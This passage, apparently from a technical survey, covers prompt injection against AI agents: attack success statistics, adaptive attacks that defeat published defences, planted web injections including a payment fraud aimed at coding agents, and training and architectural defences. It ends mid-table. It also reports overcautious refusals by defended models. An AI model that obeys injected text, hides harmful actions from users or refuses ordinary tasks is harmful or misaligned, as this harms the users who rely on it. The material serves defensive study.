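Requiring attacks to hide the harmful action also greatly reduced the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the judges' criteria in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. A user who learns about the action from the agent's answer may be able to undo a calendar change but not the theft of a password, so the 16% figure is more relevant for theft.

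Attack success rates also differed by setting, at 4.8% for tool-calling agents, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% on computer use, nearly twice its rate on tool use.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An attacker emailing a stranger would know much less. But the participants had only one turn, so the bound does not cover an attacker who can respond to what the agent does.

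### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The table gives the results for that rate and for the lowest (Claude Opus 4.5) and highest (Gemini 2.5 Pro) attack success rates in the Gray Swan competition.

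| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they seldom are. Under that assumption, a model with a seventeenfold lower attack success rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

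One reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Imagine 100 scenarios, of which one always falls to an attack and 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only one. More generally, if scenario $s$ has success rate $p_s$ and the average over $S$ scenarios is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[1 - (1 - p_s)^n\big] \le 1 - (1 - \bar{p})^n$$

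so the simple formula exaggerates how many scenarios an attacker will eventually break. The competition shows the size of the error. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13, or 35%. They could choose where to spend their effort, which accounts for some of the gap, but differences in difficulty probably account for much of it.

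Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, show the same pattern. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat. With independent attempts, the chance would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and practically 100% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. (If those attempts were independent, 200 failures would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.)

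Attempts are also not independent, because attackers learn from earlier ones, and this helps the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of attempts to find a text that works against Claude Opus 4.5, but could then expect it to work about half the time. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

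Success rates in competitions are low largely because they include the failed attempts entrants make while searching for a text that works. A real attacker would try to send only texts like the about 2% of distinct submissions that succeeded in the two competitions Damianakis and Psounis examined.

The success rate per attempt matters most for an attacker who will accept any victim. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who sends one untested email to each of 10,000 strangers can expect 50 successes. An attacker who wants a particular company's files has to find some text that works on that company's agent, so the share of scenarios in which somebody eventually succeeded is a better guide than the rate per attempt.

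### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks on every system, which takes little effort and lets researchers compare the results directly. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows something about the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

In the Gray Swan data, none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked when the researchers reran them on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test made of those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, although people who attacked Opus directly succeeded in 13 scenarios. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

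To limit misuse, the organisers released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. This was responsible, but anyone who used the set to test those closed models would learn almost nothing about their security.

#### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences. Nine aim to prevent or detect prompt injection, and the other three include protection against jailbreaks. For most of the twelve, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence.

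| Defence | Approach | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting that marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting that repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 96% |
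| Protect AI and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector for injections and jailbreaks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Detector that compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran those attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1%. The original DataSentinel paper had reported that the detector missed hardly any attacks. In the new test, the attacker had to evade the detector and also make the application's model do a different job, such as sorting spam instead of judging sentiment. The model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

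These rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original type of test, and the tests differ in difficulty. The rates are also for a very capable attacker. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power and let the attacker see the detectors' confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure the effort required. A product that hides its scores and blocks an account after a few suspicious messages would be harder to attack.

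The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. One person can publish or sell a working attack, so a defender can't rely on most attackers being unskilled.

The results are strong evidence against treating a low success rate for fixed attacks as proof of security, but weaker evidence against using the defences at all. Nasr and colleagues regard detectors as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks. All twelve defences try either to keep the model from obeying injected text or to detect it, so the results are not evidence against removing permissions the agent doesn't need.

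#### What common benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can contain hundreds of tests and still use very few kinds of attack. AgentDojo's 629 tests come from combining tasks, and the same injection template can appear in all of them with only the attacker's request changed. Damianakis and Psounis sorted the templates in four agent benchmarks into their six classes. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's templates that use each class.

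| Class | Agent Security Bench | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Structural spoofing | 40 | 20 | 94 | 82 |
| Obfuscation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Social engineering | 0 | 0 | 89 | 64 |
| Scenario framing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output coercion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of templates | 2,000 | 105 | 36 | 11 |

These benchmarks each cover two to four of the six classes, if a class counts as covered when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. None of their templates use scenario framing. A low success rate on AgentDojo is therefore no evidence about attacks that assign the model a role or dictate the form of its answer. Agent Security Bench has by far the most templates but covers only two classes.

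Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks publish their coverage, include several distinct templates for every class, and add attacks by people who faced a live defence. The last recommendation matters most, because developers could still tune a defence to the wording of a fixed benchmark that covered all six classes, and most disclosed incidents in the PIAtlas study needed only one or two classes.

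### Newer models

Developers have made progress against known attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The company has since updated the model twice, most recently to Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

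A record benchmark score shows that a model resists the benchmark's attacks better than earlier models did, but not how well it would resist an attacker who kept trying. In preliminary work from late 2026, Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to refine AgentDojo's injections against models including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. The attacker knew the user's task and could adapt to each response. It succeeded at least once on a "high" share of tasks, although they have not yet published the figure. They conclude that tests with fixed injections clearly understate how exposed these models are.

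Capability alone does not seem to make a model resistant. Across the models in the Gray Swan competition, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success ($r = -0.31$), and with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Which developer made the model, and presumably how it was trained, mattered more.

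### Injected text on the open web

Laboratory tests start with an attacker who wants to succeed, so they don't show what people actually put on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as real injections. The other matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

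The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, but on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The website's own operator had placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 2% were in comments and other user contributions.

Many of the operators seem to have been defending their sites rather than attacking anyone. To study why people planted injections, the researchers added 3,312 more from targeted searches of two other databases. The table covers the combined 15,387 injections, each of which can have several purposes.

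| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system or degrading its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data or revealing a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but most disruptive injections are requests for useless output such as random numbers. The main targets are programs that collect website content without the owner's permission. Of the disruptive injections, 157 were attempts to make the system run commands, some of them destructive. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to obtain data, although data theft is the aim of many of the best-known demonstrations.

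The scan gives a minimum because it could find only known phrases, mostly in English, and did not cover pages behind a login. A site can also show injected text only to AI agents and harmless text to everyone else, including Common Crawl. An attacker who wants one company's data would be more likely to send an email than to publish a page.

#### Whether models follow it

The researchers then chose 100 distinct injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

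The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received only the page's text, 1.1% with the page's code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% with the server's complete response. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code helps a model recognise text that the page hides from people. But the lower rates are not entirely due to resistance, because the longer formats often exceeded what a model could read at once, and about a quarter of the runs with the complete response ended in an error.

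Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of injections in plain text. In six runs, a model's answer identified the injection but the model followed it anyway, so a warning does not guarantee that the model did not follow the instruction.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from ordinary browsing. If an assistant read pages at random as plain text, it would encounter injected text on about eight pages per million and follow about 4% of what it found:

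$$\frac{8}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.039 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}$$

The assistant would therefore obey roughly one injection per three million pages, and that one would most likely be a prank or an attempt to deter scrapers. The estimate does not apply to an assistant that attackers target, because they can promote a page in search results or write to the user directly, and they can test the injected text beforehand.

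#### Google's measured increase

Google scanned several versions of the same archive and published the results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to influence summaries or search rankings, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few injections were written to steal data, and some were written to delete the files on a user's computer. Google considered the destructive ones unlikely to work and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced techniques in published research.

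Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, though at that pace the number would triple in a year. Google did not publish the counts, so the size of the threat is unclear. The rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive's contents also change from month to month, which could account for part of a small increase. The trend is still plausible, and Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

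### Fraud, criminal tools and confirmed losses

More deliberate attacks had appeared by July 2026, when the security company Zscaler described two campaigns it had found on live websites. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the operators of both had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages.

One site posed as the documentation for programming software. Hidden text told coding agents that they needed a three-dollar licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The site also tried to defraud human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told agents to treat the site as genuine.

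Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent, using 26 models in an isolated environment. Four models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the imitation of DeBank legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site. This supports letting an agent check claims against a source that the attacker doesn't control. The tests didn't measure how many agents visited the pages outside the laboratory.

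A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Even if their methods were old, such tools could matter because they would let people without specialist knowledge attempt attacks. Their development is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses the tools or how well they work.

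The evidence from outside the laboratory thus concerns different points in an attack, and it becomes thinner towards the end.

| Type of evidence | What investigators have found |
|---|---|
| Text planted | 12,075 injections in the Common Crawl scan, a 32% rise in Google's malicious category, and two fraud campaigns |
| Attempts on users | Microsoft's reports of links that try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories |
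| Losses confirmed | None in these reports |

Planted text causes a loss only if it reaches a user's assistant, the assistant obeys it, and nothing blocks the action. Counting web pages that contain such text therefore overstates the number of victims, perhaps enormously. Confirmed losses probably undercount victims, because a loss can be hard to notice or trace. The fraudsters Zscaler described asked for only three dollars, which a programmer might take for an ordinary software fee. An attacker can also ask the agent to leave the action out of its answer, as participants did thousands of times in the Gray Swan competition. Unless the application records what the agent read before it paid, a victim who complains may be unable to show that a web page caused the payment.

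## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Much of the difference between models in these tests probably comes from training. A developer can train a model on many examples of injected text so that it becomes more likely to carry on with the user's task. This training does not change the model's tools or permissions, so a successful attack can still do as much harm as before.

### The instruction hierarchy

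*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, attributes many attacks to the fact that models often gave a developer's rules the same priority as text from untrusted sources. It proposes ranking the system message first, the user's message second, the model's own earlier output third and tool results last.

A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher-ranking ones. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned with the developer's instructions and the chatbot should comply. An order to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned. So is a question about the equations of fluid flow, because it has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can, and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

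To make aligned training examples, Wallace and colleagues split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. They trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. For web browsing, they trained a second model to add instructions to search results and rewarded it for confusing the first model. They still trained the first model to answer the user's question correctly.

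They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning made the target answers more likely, and reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of responses people prefer. Training therefore favoured following compatible instructions and answering as though the conflicting ones were absent.

Training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%. In one test, similar to Goodside's from 2022, the text to be translated contained a command. A comparison model obeyed the command, but the trained model translated it into Spanish. However, the trained model became worse at answering innocent questions about its system message and harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

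OpenAI has since separated its own system-level instructions from those of application developers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels as system, developer, user and tool responses. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, imply that by default lower-ranking text should not override a higher-ranking instruction, however authoritative it sounds. They compiled a six-level ranking from several vendors' documents.

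| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's fixed rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
| High | The application developer's prompt and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier answers and working notes |
| None | Tool results, web pages, documents, messages from subordinate agents and automatically saved memories |

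Vendors disagree about how much a model should trust its own earlier answers. This matters for security because an answer may repeat something the model read in a stranger's email.

### Spotlighting: marking text without retraining

A developer who cannot retrain a model can use the system prompt to tell it which instructions take priority. Wallace and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that training a model to follow the ranking worked far better.

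Microsoft's Spotlighting also changes how untrusted text looks to the model. The application can put delimiters around the piano seller's email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole email. The system prompt then instructs the model to treat text in this form as data and not to follow instructions in it. The inserted characters are harder to counterfeit than a pair of delimiters because they run through the whole email.

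However the application marks the data, the rule for handling marked text is itself part of the prompt, and the model may not follow it. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested five simpler defences that also rely on the prompt alone. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, delimiters around the data reduced the success rate of the best hand-written attack only from 51% to 50%. Adding one example of an attack with the correct response cut the rate to 0.5%, but on the older Llama-7B it was still 45% with such an example. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break several defences, including spotlighting itself.

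### StruQ: reserved separators

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) combined marking with training. The application passes the instruction and the data separately to a front end, ordinary code that joins them with special tokens reserved as separators. The front end deletes copies of these tokens from the data, repeating the search until none remain, so an attacker cannot forge the exact boundary. The researchers call the result a structured query.

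The separators show the model where the data begins, but it still has to learn to ignore instructions in the data. Chen and colleagues left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from an unrelated example to the data, skipping examples that had no data. Half of these additions began with a fake answer, which made the original task look finished. The target was always the answer to the original instruction.

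In the 2024 tests, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against the trained versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and the models remained about as useful as before. Automated attacks tailored to each task succeeded much more often. Injected text written by a language model succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. A method that used the target model's internal calculations succeeded more than half the time on both.

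### SecAlign: learning from pairs of responses

StruQ's training makes the right response more likely. Chen and colleagues argue in *SecAlign* that this does little to make the attacker's preferred response less likely, because a model has an enormous number of possible responses. They therefore use pairs of responses to train the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction over a response to the injected one. This is a form of preference optimisation, which developers also use to make models polite or truthful.

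In one SecAlign training example, the instruction is to write a Python function for a task, and the data specifies the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime. SecAlign adds the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" from another example to the data. The preferred response is the Python function, and the rejected response is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both responses come from existing training data, so nobody has to write attacks or judge answers.

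Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}$ | The loss, which training tries to reduce |
| $x$ | The whole input, including the question about dinosaurs |
| $y_w$ | The preferred response, the Python function |
| $y_l$ | The rejected response, the answer about dinosaurs |
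| $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | The probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to input $x$ |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | The same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training |
| $g(y)$ | How far training has raised or lowered the logarithm of the probability of response $y$ |
| $\beta$ | A constant, here 0.1, that sets how strongly the frozen copy restrains the changes |
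| $\sigma(z)$ | The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 |
| $\log$ | The natural logarithm |

At the start the two models are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Python function and cuts that of the dinosaur answer to a thousandth of its original value. The loss falls to

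$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \log 2 - 0.1 \log 0.001) \approx -\log \sigma(0.76) \approx 0.38$$

If training had only doubled the probability of the function, the loss would still be 0.66. Most of the improvement here comes from making the wrong answer less likely.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack in the original tests succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 45% against StruQ and 97% with no defence. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to a five-level ranking of instructions and accounts for how serious each violation is.

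### Meta-SecAlign and the lost user requests

SecAlign made a larger model much less useful as an agent, although in earlier tests it had seemed to have almost no effect on usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and ran AgentDojo without any attacks. The share of user tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

During training, SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When the last instruction was the user's request, as it often is in an ordinary agent conversation, the model ignored it and returned an empty answer.

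Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data instead. With this change, the agent completed 84.5% of the tasks rather than 15.5%. Meta-SecAlign also has the model write both training responses itself, before the defensive training. When GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the responses, the agent completed 57.7% of the tasks and more attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on another model's answers spends part of its training learning a new style.

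The final model completed more tasks than the original Llama, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Three other models each lost one to two percentage points on AgentDojo, which is a fairer indication of how the training affects performance. Adaptive attacks still defeated Meta-SecAlign almost every time.

### Training against stronger attacks

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons for this failure. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train on weak, fixed attacks. Their objective also keeps the model's behaviour close to the frozen copy's on inputs with injected text, where the frozen copy is insecure.

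SecPO changes what the model stays close to. Let $x_0$ be the input without the injected text. An ideal model would respond to $x$ as if the injected text were absent, and would respond to $x_0$ exactly as the original model does:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_0) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_0)$$

Nobody has such a model, but developers can calculate the last term during training because they added the injected text themselves. SecPO therefore replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ in SecAlign's objective with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_0)$.

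SecPO also uses adversarial training, in which the attacks adapt to the model as it learns. For each training example, a language model writes eight candidate attacks, another scores how well they work, and the process repeats for 30 rounds. The defender then trains on the best of the 240 attempts. Chen and colleagues ran this process with a small Llama model and reused the resulting attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

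| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence (%) | Meta-SecAlign (%) | SecPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo user tasks completed, no attack | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn user tasks completed, no attack | 71.7 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| Fixed attacks on AgentDojo that succeeded | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo cases broken within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| Fixed attacks on DTaP, a varied agent benchmark, that succeeded | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

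The attacker succeeded in seven of 80 cases (8.8%), with up to 800 attempts at each, which is a much better result for the defence than if 8.8% of individual attempts had succeeded. Both changes helped on a separate test of instruction-following, where stronger training attacks alone reduced the adaptive success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective reduced it to 13.3%.

The main experiments turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, though most leading models use such reasoning. When Chen and colleagues added their stronger attacks to another training method designed for reasoning models, the success rate of attacks on DTaP fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. The benefit seems to carry over to reasoning models, but less completely.

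### OpenAI's automated attacker

Companies publish less about how they train their commercial models, but OpenAI has described its method in some detail. It trains GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, alongside the models that defend against them.

In each round, the training software chooses a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where an outsider's text could enter, such as one tool result. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The software rejects attacks that change anything an outsider couldn't realistically control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If the defender were rewarded only for resisting, it could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

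Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a few strategies, so they trained GPT-Red against many. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report that Anthropic has also used reinforcement learning to make its models resist attacks.

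GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model when the paper appeared in July 2026, resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from the Gray Swan competition. Those attacks were fixed and had been written against older models. GPT-Red could revise its attacks, but it still succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts in similar scenarios. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. On harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, although grading errors account for some of the failures.

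### What resistance costs

The benchmarks suggest that careful training now reduces performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, but a model can still become too cautious. Chen and colleagues report in *SecPO* that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B. They attribute much of the gap with GPT-5.5 to unnecessary refusals. AgentDyn has only 60 harmless tasks, so Claude completed eight fewer than GPT-5.5 and one fewer than Qwen.

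This training has a less visible drawback when the user wants the model to act on instructions in data. For example, a user might ask the email assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest notice requires. A model that ignores every instruction in an email cannot help, but one that follows any instruction relevant to the task is easy to deceive. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model reliably follow only the instructions that the user has authorised.

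However, training does not necessarily make a model worse at handling instructions as text. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that when models were asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the trained Llama did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

### Why training gives no guarantee

Training reduces the average loss over a set of examples $\mathcal{D}$, but a guarantee would have to limit the success of the best possible attack:

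$$\text{training reduces } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{L}(x)], \qquad \text{a guarantee limits } \sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{attack } x \text{ succeeds}]$$

A model's average attack success rate can be very low even if some untested text works every time. Adversarial training reduces this problem by adding harder examples, but 240 attempts per example, or even millions, cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

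The attacks that still worked against SecPO mostly relied on social engineering, presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might notice nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues also expect attackers to use more false information, which contains no instructions for a trained model to ignore.

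### The application has to label text correctly

All of these methods depend on the application correctly identifying untrusted text. StruQ, SecAlign and their successors require it to put that text in a separate part of the input. If it labels the seller's email as a message from the user, the model's training does not teach it to ignore the instructions there. He and colleagues point out that training makes correct labels a security requirement, because it teaches models to give more weight to text with a privileged label. A mislabelled email could therefore have more influence on a well-trained model than on one that gives labels little weight.

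Inputs are also harder to label correctly than researchers assume. *SecPO* gives an email from someone the user knows as an example of a trusted input. But the attacker in PromptArmor's demonstration against Slack AI was a colleague, and the Morris II worm spread through replies from the victims' own correspondents. An application can avoid some of these mistakes by treating everything except the user's own messages as untrusted, though even the user's messages may contain text pasted from a website.

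### The case for a lower success rate

Researchers who develop these methods do not generally present them as complete protection. Chen and colleagues argue in *SecPO* for several layers of defence, each of which can fail. In the earlier example of an attack that needed five conditions, each with a probability of 80%, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time. Suppose training cuts the probability that the injected text changes the model's plan from 80% to 8%, and an approval step cuts the probability that the application carries out the call from 80% to 20%. The attack then succeeds about

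$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.08 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \approx 0.8\%$$

of the time. With the approval step alone, it would succeed about 8% of the time. Training also saves the user from having to judge so many bad requests, which matters because people who see constant warnings tend to approve them.

The calculation assumes that the same text does not defeat both layers. Injected text that causes the model to treat a payment as a normal part of the task may also cause it to give the user a convincing reason to approve the payment. Training therefore combines better with a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients, than with user approval.

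Training a model to resist injections can also make attacks more expensive. In the adaptive AgentDojo test, the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90 with SecPO. These averages exclude what the attacker spent on cases where no attack succeeded, so the true increase in cost per success is larger. Even so, $35 would not deter an attacker who expected to steal a company's files.

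A more useful effect of training may be that attacks have to be longer. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) observe in *Twin Agent* that successful attacks on the strongest recent models seem to need fairly long injected texts. In their system, one agent therefore reads untrusted material and passes only short hints to another, which carries out the actions. This limit would offer little protection to a model that obeyed any one-line command, so its value depends partly on training. But the observation covers only current attacks, and a short text that worked would get through the limit.

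## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Training reduces the number of injections that work but doesn't stop them all, so developers also have to plan for the ones that succeed. Even if the piano seller's email completely controls the model that reads it, the seller can get only what the software around the model allows. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests defences on the assumption that the attacker already controls the model. The researchers insert the harmful tool call directly, without trying to deceive a model, and check whether the surrounding software stops it. The result depends mainly on that software, so a model that happens to resist an attack can't make a weak defence look strong.

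### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads text from untrusted sources. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

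Suppose the user asks for a summary of the newest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text in a variable, VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise VAR1, so the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display VAR2. It never receives the text of the email or the summary. If the email contains an instruction to forward the calendar, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot forward anything.

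Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. It must never pass on free text, which could contain another injection.

The seller can still falsify the summary, or use it to persuade the user to copy private data into a website. A user who pastes an attacker's text into a request gives it directly to the privileged model. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would also undo the protection.

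Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but injected text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's own design, CaMeL, addresses this weakness by tracking where each piece of data came from, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Before it has any contact with outside data, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter then runs the program step by step, labelling every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call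 these labels capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which gave a program permission to use a file. Each tool has a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels and permits or refuses the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the contact address in the piano seller's email and write to it saying that Friday is convenient. The program has three steps.

| Step | Source of the values | Check |
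|---|---|---|
| Fetch the newest email | The seller | The policy always permits reading mail |
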